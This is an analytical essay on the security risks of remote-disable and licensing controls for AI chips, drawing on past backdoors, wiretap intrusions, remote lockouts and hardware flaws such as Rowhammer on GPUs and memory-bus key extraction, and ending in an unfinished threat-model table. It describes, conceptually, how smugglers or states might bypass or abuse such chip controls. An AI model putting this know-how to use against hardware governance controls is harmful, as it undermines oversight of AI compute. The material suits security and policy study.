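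A firewall needs unpredictable numbers to make encryption keys. In 2008 Juniper began producing them with Dual EC, a random number generator that the NSA had designed. Dual EC uses two public points on an elliptic curve, *P* and *Q*, and a secret internal number *s*. At each step it outputs most of the x-coordinate of *sQ* and uses the x-coordinate of *sP* as the next *s*.

Suppose an eavesdropper knows a number *d* such that *P* = *dQ*. From one output, the eavesdropper can reconstruct the point *sQ* and multiply it by *d*. Since *d*(*sQ*) = *s*(*dQ*) = *sP*, this gives the generator's next internal number, which lets the eavesdropper predict every later output. Dual EC leaves out 2 of the 32 bytes in the coordinate, so the eavesdropper has to try up to 65,536 possibilities, which takes a computer very little time. Nobody has publicly shown a practical way to do this without *d*.

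Anyone who knows *d* therefore has a master key, and *Q* acts as the matching public key. Juniper had chosen its own *Q* but never explained how, so outsiders cannot tell whether anyone knew the original *d*. In 2012 someone with access to Juniper's source code replaced *Q* with another point, presumably one whose *d* they knew. Juniper distributed the altered software in its official releases until December 2015.

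Juniper had said in 2013 that Dual EC's known weakness should not affect its firewalls, because a second generator scrambled the output. Checkoway and colleagues found that a programming mistake kept the second generator from running in the default configuration. The laboratory that certified ScreenOS had missed the mistake. In the 2008 release, a random number that each firewall sends when setting up a connection had also grown from 20 bytes to 32, which happened to reveal enough of Dual EC's output for the attack. To test their explanation, the researchers bought a NetScreen firewall, installed their own *Q* and decrypted each connection using only that connection's traffic.

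The change exposed every NetScreen firewall that ran an affected version, including some in the US government. Nobody has said publicly how much traffic the intruders read. By April 2013 someone had also added a simpler backdoor to ScreenOS, a hard-coded password that gave administrator access to anyone who knew it.

The intruders at Juniper replaced the public key, *Q*, so they did not need to steal the master key that went with it. Juniper's tests could not detect the swap, because Dual EC's output looks equally random whichever *Q* it uses. An AI chip that kept its authorizer's public key in firmware could be vulnerable to the same substitution if someone altered the firmware before the manufacturer signed it. But the change would be much easier to notice in a deadman's switch, because a chip with the wrong key would reject the authorizer's genuine licenses and stop, and its owner would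 report the failure the same day.

An off command would give less warning. A chip with the wrong key would work normally until the authorizer tried to stop it, perhaps years later. Regular tests on a few chips could reveal that an intruder had replaced the original key, but the chips would pass if the intruder had added a second key and left the first in place.

### Wiretaps in Athens and the United States

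Phone companies build wiretap functions into their exchanges to carry out court orders. In 2004 and 2005, intruders used such a function to listen to the Greek prime minister's phone calls. In *The Athens Affair* (2007), Prevelakis and Spinellis reconstructed the operation from parliamentary testimony and other records.

The exchanges belonged to Vodafone Greece and came from the Swedish company Ericsson. Their wiretap function had two parts. One copied calls and sent the copies to the police. The other let the phone company's staff enter court orders, which an auditor could compare with the active taps. Vodafone had not bought the wiretap option, but a software upgrade in early 2003 included the part that copied calls without the part that would have exposed an unauthorized tap.

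In August 2004, just before the Athens Olympics, the intruders added their own software to three exchanges. It activated the dormant function and copied calls from about 100 phones to phones the intruders had registered. They tapped the prime minister, his wife, several ministers, senior military officers, peace activists and an employee of the US embassy. Their software left its own components out of the list of running programs, and a disguised command could switch off the exchange's log.

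Vodafone noticed nothing until January 2005, when the intruders updated their software and some text messages stopped arriving. Ericsson investigated and found the equivalent of about 6,500 lines of unauthorized code. Vodafone removed it immediately, which probably warned the intruders before the police could trace their phones. The company also lost access logs and destroyed visitor records during the investigation. A Greek regulator fined it €76 million. Prevelakis and Spinellis could not establish who was responsible or whether an insider had helped.

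Spinellis noted that Blaze saw the affair as evidence that built-in wiretap interfaces attract abuse, while another researcher, Steven Bellovin, also stressed good logging. For AI chips, the most worrying part is that the function was unused. A manufacturer might build a remote-disable feature into every chip but activate it only in some export markets, leaving customers elsewhere with a feature they did not use and had no reason to monitor. A chip that obeyed only cryptographically signed orders would be harder to hijack than the Athens system, where the intruders could start a tap without a signature.

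US phone companies also have wiretap systems, which a 1994 law requires. In 2024 American officials disclosed that Salt Typhoon, a hacking group they link to the Chinese government, had broken into several of these companies. Gallagher (2026), in *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack*, puts the number at nine or more, including Verizon, AT&T and Lumen. The hackers targeted the phones of leading politicians, including Donald Trump, then a presidential candidate. ITPro's *Salt Typhoon attack on US congressional email system* reports that a White House official said the hackers had recorded calls by "very senior" political figures, and that the FBI later said the group had hit organizations in more than 80 countries.

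In a joint statement in November 2024, the FBI and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA said the hackers had stolen call records, compromised a limited number of people's private communications, and copied some information that was subject to court-ordered requests from law enforcement. The statement does not say that the hackers broke in through the wiretap systems, although people often describe the breach that way, or that they used those systems to start new taps. TechTarget notes an earlier Wall Street Journal report that the group may have reached the systems that phone companies use to answer court-ordered requests.

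Later official disclosures point to a broader problem but do not settle that question. In August 2025, the United States and 12 partner countries warned that Chinese state-sponsored hackers were targeting networks in many industries, according to the law-firm blog Alston Privacy. In November 2026, journalists obtained a report that CISA had commissioned in 2022 and withheld for four years. The report described the state of American phone networks as "perilous and untenable", according to Reuters' *US was warned of telecom security risks years before Salt Typhoon*.

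Senator Ron Wyden said Congress could have prevented the hacks if CISA had published the report when it was written, but that may be too optimistic. Two former officials told Gallagher that the hackers did not get in through SS7, an old protocol that connects phone networks and one of the weaknesses described in the report. One of the officials said the group had used SS7 only for some early reconnaissance.

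The government's own surveillance systems have proved vulnerable too. Reid, Lyngaas and colleagues (2026), in *FBI investigating ‘suspicious’ cyber activities on critical surveillance network*, reported a suspected breach of an FBI system for managing wiretaps and surveillance warrants. A month later the FBI classified the breach as a "major incident", according to Thomas (2026), in *FBI Warns Congress*. The system held personal details of people under investigation and records of whom they had called, but not the content of the calls. The intruders got in through an outside vendor. Several news outlets named China as the suspect, but in March it was unclear whether the breach was connected to Salt Typhoon.

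This evidence shows that spies want the records kept for a control system, but not that a foreign state could forge an order to an AI chip. A foreign intelligence service could use a list of wiretap targets to learn which of its agents the FBI had noticed. A register of chip locations would be a similar target.

### Viasat's modems

The attack on Viasat is the best evidence that intruders can turn an operator's remote control against its customers' hardware. On February 24, 2022, as Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, tens of thousands of modems in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe lost their connection to Viasat's KA-SAT communications satellite.

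Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022) traced the failure to an intrusion into a ground network. The attackers exploited a misconfigured remote-access device, reached the part of the network that managed the modems, and sent "legitimate, targeted management commands" to many modems at once. The commands overwrote data in the modems' memory, and without that data the modems could not connect to the network. Most of the modems that were lost went offline within 45 minutes.

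Reversemode (2022), a security researcher's blog, offered some independent confirmation. The researcher compared memory copied from a damaged modem and a working one, and found corruption that matched Viasat's description. Slowik (2024), in *Reviewing the 2022 KA-SAT Incident and Implications for Distributed Communication Environments*, adds that the attackers used the management systems to deliver AcidRain, a program that erases devices. A separate attack was flooding the network with traffic at the same time. The US government and others blamed Russia for both attacks. Slowik thinks at least two teams were involved and finds it reasonable to link AcidRain to Sandworm, a Russian military intelligence unit.

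The damage spread beyond Ukraine. More than 5,000 wind turbines made by the German company Enercon, with a combined capacity of about 11 gigawatts, lost contact with their operators. The turbines switched to automatic operation and kept generating electricity, whereas a chip with a deadman's switch would eventually have stopped working without contact.

Viasat said a factory reset could fully restore the modems, but replacing them was faster for many customers, and the company had shipped nearly 30,000 replacements within five weeks. A data center has technicians on site, so it could probably reset its machines sooner than thousands of households could. But a factory reset might not help if a key is fixed in a chip's circuits.

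The attackers used a general management channel that could change the memory of Viasat's modems, which had no feature designed to disable them permanently or on a regulator's orders. Many data centers already have similar tools for updating and restarting servers, so an AI chip without a remote-disable feature may still face some of this risk. Fleet Intelligence would be less useful to such an attacker if its agent can only read data, as Nvidia says.

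### Locks in farm machines and trains

Remote locks have also worked. In May 2022, CNN reported that Russian soldiers had taken 27 farm machines, worth nearly $5 million, from a John Deere dealership in the occupied Ukrainian city of Melitopol. The dealership could track the machines by GPS, and some went to Chechnya, more than 1,000 kilometers away. The thieves could not start the harvesters because they had been locked remotely.

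This is what supporters of chip controls hope would happen to smuggled accelerators. But the evidence is thin. CNN's account relied on an unnamed businessman, who also said the thieves had found people to help them try to bypass the lock. It is unclear whether they succeeded. A few months later, a researcher known as Sick Codes showed at a hacking conference in Las Vegas that someone with physical access could take control of the computer in a Deere tractor's display. His demonstration did not involve a stolen harvester, but the thieves in Chechnya had the same physical access.

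The thieves also seem to have been unprepared, since they left the machines able to report their position and possibly to receive the order to lock. A professional chip smuggler would keep the chips offline. The case is therefore better evidence of how locks work against careless thieves than against the buyers whom export controls are meant to stop. Still, it suggests that a lock can make stolen equipment less valuable even if it can be broken.

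In Poland, lawful owners could not start their own trains. In 2022 the regional railway Koleje Dolnośląskie sent several Impuls trains, built by the Polish company Newag, to an independent workshop called SPS for maintenance. The trains would not start afterwards, although the mechanics had followed the manual. SPS hired three members of Dragon Sector, a Polish hacking team, to examine the trains' software.

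In December 2023, the researchers reported that some versions of the software contained the coordinates of rival repair workshops and would disable a train that had spent at least ten days at one of them. Other versions reacted to a replaced part or a particular date. The researchers examined the software of roughly 30 trains belonging to several railways and found locks of some kind in most of them. An undocumented sequence of button presses in the driver's cab could unlock some of the trains.

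Newag denied installing the locks, suggested that someone else had altered the software, and called the accusations slander by a competitor. It sued the three researchers and SPS for copyright infringement and unfair competition. Polish prosecutors opened a criminal investigation into the locks. When the researchers described the legal proceedings at a conference in Hamburg in December 2024, the civil cases were still under way and no court had decided who wrote the code.

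If the researchers are right about both the locks and their author, the manufacturer itself misused the feature, and stronger protection against hackers would not have helped. The reported locks resemble geofencing in an AI chip, except that nobody had told the customers. They also show that a location lock can work without a message from outside, using only the train's own GPS receiver. SPS's experts could examine the software because they were able to copy it from the trains. Encrypted firmware would make a similar investigation of a chip much harder, which is a good reason to require disclosure and independent inspection of any lock.

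### CrowdStrike's faulty update

The most disruptive case was caused by a security company's own update, with no attacker, thief or hidden code involved. CrowdStrike's Falcon software monitors customers' computers for signs of hacking. It does this from the core of the operating system, where a mistake can crash the whole machine. Early on July 19, 2024, CrowdStrike sent its Windows customers a small file describing new types of suspicious behavior, and within minutes their computers began to crash.

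In an analysis published the following month, CrowdStrike attributed the crashes to a mismatch between two parts of its software. The new file referred to 21 pieces of data, but the program supplied only 20. When the program tried to read the 21st, it read memory it should not have accessed, and Windows crashed. The file had passed CrowdStrike's automatic checks, and the company sent it to all customers without trying it on a small group first.

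Microsoft estimated that CrowdStrike's faulty file crashed 8.5 million computers, less than 1 percent of all Windows machines. Many of them were at airlines, banks and hospitals. Delta Air Lines alone canceled about 7,000 flights. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but most of the computers that had already crashed could not stay running long enough to download a correction. Technicians had to repair many of them one at a time.

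CrowdStrike could reach millions of machines at once through Falcon, as a chip authorizer would, although Falcon is not a remote-disable feature. An authorizer could reverse a wrongful refusal by sending a valid license. A faulty update to the license check would be more like CrowdStrike's accident, because the chip might no longer be able to accept a correction. CrowdStrike later began sending files like the faulty one to customers in stages, and a chip manufacturer could do the same with firmware. But if an authorizer delayed licenses in this way, some chips' licenses would run out.

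### What the cases share

In Athens and at Juniper and Viasat, the intruders got into systems that the product's own operators or programmers used, then used or altered what was already there, so they did not have to break strong cryptography. Checkoway and colleagues argue that adding a secret way into software that has none usually takes extensive changes, which somebody may notice, whereas Juniper's intruders only had to change a constant and the test value that went with it. A signed license does not remove this problem, because intruders could also get in through the authorizer's employees, computers or software suppliers.

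Victims discovered spying much later than shutdowns. The Juniper substitution lasted more than three years, and the Athens taps lasted about six months before a technical glitch exposed them. Viasat's staff noticed within hours that modems were disappearing. The owner of a disabled AI chip would also notice quickly, but the theft that made the shutdown possible could have happened years earlier.

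Most of these features were in software that could be repaired or replaced. Juniper issued a new version, Vodafone removed the intruders' code, and technicians deleted CrowdStrike's file. The exception, the Clipper chip, was never widely used. As a result, there is almost no experience of attackers compromising a fixed key that millions of devices depend on.

### The features that made no news

These cases became well known because something dramatic happened, so they don't show how often such features fail. Intruders abused access or management functions in at least three of them, in Athens and at Juniper and Viasat. Three failures would be a rate of 10 percent among 30 comparable products, but 0.1 percent among 3,000. Nobody appears to have counted the comparable products, and the total would depend heavily on which ones were considered comparable.

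Phones are an important example on the other side. Since 2013, Apple's Activation Lock has prevented a thief from setting up a stolen iPhone without the owner's account details. The phone needs approval from Apple's servers before anyone can use it again, which resembles a license check. With more than a billion iPhones in use, this is one of the largest systems of its kind, and there is no public record of attackers taking over Apple's servers to lock phones in large numbers. Hackers have broken into individual accounts, however. In 2012 they got into the Apple account of the journalist Mat Honan and remotely erased his phone, tablet and laptop.

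Activation Lock is probably safer than the proposed chip controls because a phone needs approval when somebody sets it up, not every few days, so a failure at Apple would leave most phones working. Even so, citing Juniper's case but leaving out the iPhone would make remote control look more dangerous than it is.

Secrecy distorts the record in the opposite direction, because some abuses of built-in access may never have been discovered and companies may have kept quiet about others. No outside test could have revealed Juniper's altered constant, and Reid and colleagues note that breaches of the FBI's systems rarely become public. Shutdowns are harder to hide, so the public record is probably more complete for them than for spying.

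A better estimate would count the later failures among all products that had a particular feature in a given year, including failures that companies reported only to regulators or insurers. Without that count, these eight cases cannot show whether the 1 percent yearly chance of compromise used in the earlier cost calculation is too high or too low.

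## Are hardware flaws worse than software flaws?

A hardware flaw is often worse than a software flaw once someone knows how to use it. It can give an attacker control beneath the operating system, and the manufacturer may be unable to repair chips it has already sold. But software flaws are much more common, and attackers can use many of them over the internet. For a remote-disable feature, the danger depends mostly on whether an update can change the faulty part.

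### Six ways to compare flaws

The table describes typical flaws in five parts of a computer. Microcode is a set of internal instructions that a processor uses to carry out complicated operations. Manufacturers can usually correct it with a small patch that the computer loads each time it starts.

| Where the flaw is | Can the manufacturer repair it? | What does an attacker gain? | How long do affected units stay in use? | How hard is it to find? | Does it need physical access? | How many units share it? |
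|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuits | No, but software can sometimes block it | Often other users' data or full control | Until the owner replaces the chip | Very hard | Sometimes | Every chip of that design |
| Boot ROM | Rarely, after the chip leaves the factory | Full control from startup | Until the owner replaces the chip | Hard | Often | Every chip with that ROM |
| Microcode or firmware | Usually, with an update | Control beneath the operating system | Until the owner installs the update | Hard | Rarely, but often administrator rights | Every chip with that version |
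| Driver | Yes, with an update | Often control of the operating system | Until the owner installs the update | Moderately hard | No, but the attacker must run a program on the machine | Every computer with that version |
| Application | Yes, often within days | What the application can reach, sometimes more | Until the owner installs the update | Easiest | No | Depends on its popularity |

The ability to repair a flaw matters most, because repair limits how long the other problems last. A flaw that an update can fix is dangerous mainly until owners install the update, and some never do.

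How much an attacker gains by taking over a program depends on its privileges, meaning what it is allowed to do on the computer. An application can usually open only its own user's files, while the kernel, the core of the operating system, can read all of the computer's memory. Boot code runs before the kernel and can alter it, so an attacker who controls the boot code controls everything that loads afterwards.

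Cloud companies generally expect servers to last five or six years. An unrepairable flaw in an AI chip sold in December 2026 could therefore matter until about 2032, or later if the chip moves to a second owner.

Hardware flaws are harder to find because chip designs are secret, so researchers often have to infer what a circuit does from timing measurements or microscope images. This secrecy protects users for a while, but it also delays the honest researchers who would report the flaws.

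Needing physical access to the chip is a serious obstacle for a hacker in another country, but not for a smuggler who wants to remove a license check, because the smuggler already has it.

The number of units that share a flaw determines how much one discovery is worth to an attacker.

### The Tegra flaw that some owners welcomed

Nvidia's Tegra X1 is a mobile processor used in the Nintendo Switch and Nvidia's Shield TV. Its boot ROM has a recovery mode that loads software over USB when the device cannot start normally. Once a device has left the factory, recovery mode should accept only software signed by the manufacturer.

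*Vulnerability Disclosure* (Temkin, 2018) describes a way to run any program in recovery mode without a signature. The cause was a buffer overflow, an error in which a program copies more data into a block of memory than the block can hold. The attacker's program could run before the chip had blocked access to its secrets, so it could read keys stored in the fuses. The attacker needed physical access to the device's USB connection, according to *CVE-2018-6242 Detail*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database.

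Nintendo had sold nearly 18 million Switches by the end of March 2018, and Temkin thought all of them had the flaw. The Register's *I got 99 secure devices but a Nintendo Switch ain't one* (2018) explained that the factory could make small corrections to the boot ROM during production, but nobody could change it afterwards. *ShofEL2, a Tegra X1 and Nintendo Switch exploit*, an account of the same flaw by the hacking group fail0verflow, called the existing consoles "vulnerable, forever". Consoles with a corrected chip appeared later that year.

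Some owners welcomed the flaw because it let them run software that Nintendo had not approved. It also helped with repairs. *Unbricking SHIELD TV (2015) with a Bootrom Exploit* (Lu, 2022) describes a seven-year-old Shield TV that would no longer start. Only Nvidia could sign the recovery software needed to revive it, so Lu used the flaw to get around the signature check.

The Tegra's signature scheme was sound, but an error in the surrounding code let owners skip the check, and Nvidia could not fix the devices it had already sold. A license check in an AI chip's boot ROM could fail in the same way. The AI chip's owner might also be able to copy an attestation key from the fuses and fake the chip's location.

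Attackers can exploit some boot ROM flaws without touching the device. NVD's *CVE-2018-6240 Detail* describes another Tegra flaw that a user with kernel privileges could exploit. A hacker who had already broken into the operating system could use it to gain deeper access to the chip.

### Circuit flaws that software can block

Researchers disclosed Spectre and Meltdown in January 2018. Both arise from the way processor circuits save time. A processor starts work on instructions before it is clear whether they will be needed, and it discards the results if they aren't. But the discarded work leaves traces in the cache, a small and very fast memory, and a program can detect those traces by measuring how long it takes to read data.

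Meltdown let an ordinary program read the kernel's memory on most Intel processors of the previous two decades. Spectre affected processors from Intel, AMD and Arm, and let one program trick another into exposing its data. Neither attack required physical access.

Nobody could rewire the processors, so operating-system developers hid most of the kernel's memory while ordinary programs were running, and chipmakers issued new microcode. Within three weeks of the disclosure, Intel asked customers to stop installing its first microcode update because some computers were restarting unexpectedly.

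The repairs also slowed computers. In January 2018, Intel tested servers and measured a performance loss of 2 percent or less on standard calculation benchmarks, 4 percent on simulated stock trades, and 18 percent on a storage test that left the processor no spare capacity. A data center that lost 18 percent would need about 22 percent more machines to do the same work. In 2022, researchers at ETH Zurich found a related flaw, Retbleed, and measured slowdowns of 14 to 39 percent from its repairs.

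A comparable repair could be expensive for AI chips. If an hour of a chip's time is worth $2, as in the earlier cost calculation, slowing a million chips by 5 percent would waste about $876 million of computing time a year.

Nvidia cites the quick response to Spectre and Meltdown in its case against kill switches, but for chips already in use, that response reduced the danger without removing the cause. Software can therefore partly make up for faulty circuits, but it may slow the chips down.

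Apple blocked a circuit flaw at much lower cost, though only after spies had used it. In 2023 the Russian security company Kaspersky disclosed Operation Triangulation, a spying campaign against iPhones, including some belonging to its own employees. The attack arrived in an iMessage and worked without the victim opening or clicking anything, according to Kaspersky (2023). It combined four previously unknown flaws to take complete control of the phone.

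One of the four flaws involved hardware registers, small storage locations in the chip's circuits. Recent iPhones have a hardware protection that should stop attackers from changing the most sensitive parts of the kernel's memory, even after they have broken into the kernel. The attackers got around it by writing data, a destination address and a short checksum to registers that Apple's own firmware never used. SecurityWeek reported that Kaspersky thought the registers were probably meant for debugging or left in by mistake. Kaspersky said on its research site, Securelist, that its experts did not fully understand the flaw even after months of work.

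The registers were in Apple's A12 to A16 chips, according to iTnews' *"Forgotten" debugging registers enabled Triangulation exploit against iPhones*. Apple introduced those chips between 2018 and 2022. It blocked access to the registers with software updates, including iOS 16.6 (listed in Tenable's *CVE-2023-38606*), but the registers are still in the phones.

Triangulation is strong evidence for one of Nvidia's warnings, because an undocumented interface in a popular chip did not stay secret and capable attackers used it against people. It is weaker evidence that such an interface is permanently dangerous, because Apple could block it. The attackers also needed ordinary software flaws to reach the interface.

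### The key that every AMD processor shared

In 2024, Google researchers found that they could make AMD processors accept microcode AMD had not written. They called the flaw EntrySign. Solar Designer (2025) quotes their explanation in *AMD Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability*, a post to a security mailing list.

An AMD processor checks AMD's signature on the fingerprint of a microcode patch, as other chips do with firmware. The patch includes AMD's public key, and the processor compares the key's fingerprint with one stored in the chip. These checks are safe only if nobody can produce two different files with the same fingerprint.

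AMD computed the fingerprints with CMAC, a function for detecting changes to messages between parties who share a secret key. Anyone who has that key can alter a file and then add a correction that restores the original fingerprint. Every AMD processor in the affected generations needed the same key to check patches, so an attacker who read it from one chip could attack them all.

Google's researchers recognized the key as an example from a public NIST document. AMD had used it in its Zen processors from the first generation until at least the fourth. The researchers used it to create their own private key and a matching public key with the same fingerprint as AMD's. They could then sign any microcode without AMD's private key.

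TechSpot noted that an attacker needed administrator rights on the computer. The attacker also had to reload the malicious microcode after each restart. The biggest worry was that the microcode could expose data protected by confidential computing, which is supposed to keep a cloud customer's data safe even from the cloud company's own administrators.

SecurityWeek's *AMD Patches CPU Vulnerability That Could Break Confidential Computing Protections* reports that the error was in the patch loader, which is stored in the processor's read-only memory. AMD still fixed the flaw with an update that gives the processor a more secure hash function early in startup, before anyone can load a malicious patch. The original code remains in the chip but no longer controls which later patches the processor accepts.

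The repair reached customers slowly. Google told AMD about the flaw in September 2024, AMD sent its customers a fix in December, and the two companies disclosed the flaw in February 2025. In April 2026, Ubuntu's *EntrySign* (2026) still told administrators to get a startup firmware update from the maker of their computer or motherboard. By then the list of affected processors extended to the fifth Zen generation. Computers without the update could not load AMD's newest microcode and had to keep a version from October 2025.

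AMD's mistake would be much more serious in a remote-disable feature whose checking circuits nobody could override. The main design of Petrie's security blocks has no shared secret, but EntrySign shows that a strong signature scheme can fail because of a poor choice elsewhere in the check.

### Flipping bits in GPU memory

Computer memory stores each bit as an electric charge in a cell, and the cells are arranged in rows. If a program opens the same row many thousands of times in quick succession, charge can leak from the rows beside it and turn a 0 into a 1 or the reverse. Researchers have known about this effect, called Rowhammer, in ordinary computer memory for more than a decade, but nobody had shown it on a separate graphics card until 2025.

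In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) attacked an Nvidia RTX A6000, a workstation GPU that some cloud companies also rent out. They flipped only eight bits in the parts of the memory they tested, but one flip was enough to ruin an AI model. A model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, are often stored in 16 bits each, and five of those bits form an exponent that sets the number's size. Changing the highest exponent bit from 0 to 1 multiplies a typical weight by 2¹⁶ = 65,536, so a weight of 0.05 becomes about 3,277.

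One such flip reduced the accuracy of the image-recognition model ResNet50 from 80.26 percent to 0.02 percent. Across five models, average accuracy fell from 71.26 percent to 0.08 percent, no better than guessing among the 1,000 categories. The attacker had to share the GPU with the victim and get the model's weights into a vulnerable part of the memory.

The attack also required error correction to be off, which was the default on this GPU. With error correction on, the GPU stores extra check bits and can repair a single wrong bit. In the researchers' tests, turning it on slowed AI programs by 3 to 10 percent and used about 6.5 percent of the memory. Nvidia recommended error correction as the main defense.

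Attacks improved quickly in 2026. *GPUHammer* had found the equivalent of 16 bit flips per gigabyte, and a later attack called GDDRHammer raised this to 758. *GPUBreach* (2026) showed that an attacker could use flipped bits to read any part of the GPU's memory. In a test on encryption software, the attacker recovered the private key in 44 of 1,000 key exchanges, although each key stayed in memory for less than a millisecond.

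*GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reached 114,488 bit flips per gigabyte on the same A6000 model. The memory has a built-in defense that detects rows a program opens too often, and earlier attacks spent much of their time opening decoy rows to evade it. *GPUThor* found that the defense acts less often than researchers had assumed, so its attack could spend more time opening the rows that cause the flips.

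Many bit flips can overwhelm error correction. The A6000 is thought to add one byte of check data to every 16 bytes. This lets it correct one wrong bit in each group and detect two, but with three it may "correct" the data to the wrong value. With error correction on, two-bit errors crashed the A6000 about once an hour. If a cloud machine takes 0.3 hours to restart, an attacker who resumed after each restart could keep it out of service about 23 percent of the time (0.3 / 1.3).

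Lin and colleagues also used these errors to take over the host computer. They spent about four days finding suitable memory cells, then gained control of the GPU's memory in less than two minutes. The attacker needed no physical access or administrator rights, only permission to run programs on the GPU. For most of the usable errors, the last step worked only if a common memory protection was switched off on the computer.

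The leading AI chips have so far done better in tests. The H100 and similar accelerators use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which has a different structure. *GPUThor* produced no flips on the HBM chips it tested, and *GPUHammer* had earlier found none on Nvidia's A100. This does not prove that HBM is immune. Earlier laboratory tests flipped bits in an older type of HBM after a row was opened about 20,000 times, compared with about 12,300 on the A6000. Newer HBM also has its own error correction, which may hide single flips from researchers.

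Nvidia cannot replace the memory in cards it has sold. Administrators can watch for a sudden rise in corrected errors, but Lin and colleagues found that the error counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors. They recommend stronger error correction and better defenses inside the memory, but these would mostly help future GPUs.

### Stealing a key for less than $1,000

Physical access matters most for attestation, because the person who wants to cheat may own the machine. In late 2025, researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server could cheaply extract its attestation key.

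Confidential computing encrypts data in a server's memory and uses attestation to show remote customers that the protection is working. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes a device the researchers built that fits between a memory module and its slot and records the encrypted data passing through. Earlier researchers had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000, but this device cost less than $1,000, with many of its parts bought secondhand.

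The device let the attackers recover a secret key without breaking the encryption directly. The processor always encrypts the same data at the same memory address in the same way, so repeated values produce repeated patterns. The attackers compiled a dictionary of these patterns, watched the processor sign a message, and worked out the key from the entries it used. The key came from a fully updated Intel machine, and they could use it to sign false reports about any computer. The attacker must also control the server's operating system, as *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) points out, but a server's owner already does.

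The attack defeated Nvidia's confidential computing without extracting a key from an Nvidia chip. Chuang and colleagues presented an attestation from a GPU in a different computer as if it were their own, and then ran AI programs without protection. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the attack works on servers with DDR5, the current type of memory. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, reports that *WireTap*, a related attack on older DDR4 servers, took less than 45 minutes.

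Neither AMD nor Intel treated the attack as a flaw it had to repair. AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no fix because its product was never meant to resist physical attacks. Intel (2025) took the same position and, according to Chuang and colleagues, also indicated that new microcode could not change how existing processors encrypt memory. Schneier objected that customers use this technology specifically to protect data from whoever has the server.

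Cloud customers can limit themselves to machines in buildings they trust, and some services have begun checking for this. A regulator can't rely on this against smugglers, because smugglers choose where the chips are kept. O'Gara and colleagues say that controls on AI chips may need to resist tampering by attackers as capable as a state, and they list this as an open research problem. *TEE.fail* suggests that a determined hobbyist could tamper successfully with some products sold today.

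### Why software is still the more common problem

A customer who wants to break out of a rented AI server usually has easier options than Rowhammer. Cloud companies often run customers' programs in containers, which are supposed to keep the programs on a shared machine isolated from one another. Nvidia's Container Toolkit gives those containers access to the GPUs. In 2025, the security company Wiz found that a malicious container could use the toolkit to escape and take full control of the machine. The attack needed only three lines of code, according to Wiz's *NVIDIAScape*, and the flaw scored 9.0 out of 10 for severity.

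That is roughly the control that *GPUThor* achieved after four days of preparation. But Nvidia could repair the toolkit. Fidelis Security's *CVE-2025-23266* lists the corrected versions, which operators could install without replacing equipment. The vulnerability database GCVE (2025) records no known attacks using the flaw as of July 18, 2025, the day after its publication.

Software repairs can fail too. Earlier in 2025, researchers found that Nvidia had not completely fixed a previous flaw in the same toolkit. Tenable's *CVE-2025-23359* describes the remaining problem, which let an attacker change something after the toolkit had checked it but before the toolkit used it. The same type of error appeared in the toolkit again in 2026. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-24260* (2026), from Spain's cybersecurity institute, dates that flaw to July 1 and rates it 8.5. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260* lists version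 1.19.1 as the fix.

Published flaws are very common. The international catalogue of vulnerabilities gained about 40,000 entries in 2024. GCVE counted 327 records for Nvidia alone over 180 days, or nearly two a day, according to an April 2026 copy of its page. Neither figure separates hardware from software flaws or measures how much damage each flaw could do. One boot ROM flaw can affect more machines for longer than dozens of minor driver bugs.

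In Verizon's 2025 study of data breaches, attackers got in by exploiting a vulnerability in about 20 percent of cases and by using stolen passwords or other credentials in about 22 percent. Software flaws therefore do not cause most intrusions, and many attackers need no technical flaw at all. Publicly documented intrusions that depended on a flaw in a processor's circuits are rare, and Operation Triangulation is one of the few clear examples.

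An AI company that wants to avoid being hacked next year should therefore worry more about passwords and software updates than about hardware flaws. But a government that requires a remote-disable feature would be adding a part that could stay in the chips for years, and it can learn little from today's break-ins about how often attackers would target a feature that does not yet exist.

### Is a built-in control a permanent flaw?

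Nvidia calls a hard-wired kill switch "a permanent flaw beyond user control". That description is fair for a mistake in circuits that nobody can override, but too strong for a control in firmware.

A public key in the circuit pattern lasts as long as the chip. It does no harm while the matching private key is safe, so it is better to call it a permanent dependency that could become a flaw. The firmware key built into Nvidia's H100 is already such a dependency. A stolen key for an off command would be easier to exploit than a stolen firmware key, because the thief would only have to get a short message to the chips instead of getting forged firmware installed on each machine.

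A mistake in the logic of a license check could be harder to close off than Apple's registers were. Apple controlled the software between the attackers and the registers, so it could prevent access. Petrie designed his security blocks so that software could not get around them, which also makes a faulty block hard to repair. If an update could bypass a faulty block, a smuggler might find a way to use the same bypass on a working one.

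A designer could add a way to install signed corrections, which would make the control less permanent. But the chip would then depend on another key, and anyone who stole it might be able to disable the license check or change whose licenses the chip accepted.

Firmware avoids much of this difficulty. The AMD case suggests that even faulty code in read-only memory may be repairable if newer code can take over early enough during startup. It also shows that a repair can take well over a year to reach everyone. Until it does, the flaw may be as useful to an attacker as a permanent one.

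How quickly owners install an update also depends on whom the flaw hurts. Owners will want the update immediately if the flaw lets strangers stop their chips, but if it lets owners run chips without a license, some will keep the old version as long as they can, much as some Switch buyers looked for early consoles that still had the Tegra flaw. With a deadman's switch, the authorizer could refuse to license chips that had not installed the update, but this would not work if the flaw already let the chips run without licenses.

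## What could outside attackers and foreign states do?

Outside attackers could try to disable chips that other people own, or to unlock chips that a regulator has locked. The evidence that they could unlock chips is much stronger, because researchers have already defeated similar protections on hardware in their possession. If a hostile state disabled much of the world's AI computing in a crisis, the damage would be far greater, but no one has attempted this. Foreign buyers also worry that the supplier's government might use the feature as its designers intended, a risk that better engineering cannot remove.

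A *threat model* describes who the attacker is, what they want and what access they have. The table lists five for a chip with a remote-disable feature.

| Attacker | Goal | Access | Likeliest weak point | Resources | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal group | Ransom | Remote | The authorizer's servers and staff accounts | Modest | Chips stop as their licenses run out |
| Hostile state | A mass outage in a crisis | Remote, perhaps gained years earlier | The authorizer's keys and backups | An intelligence service | Chips stop in many countries |
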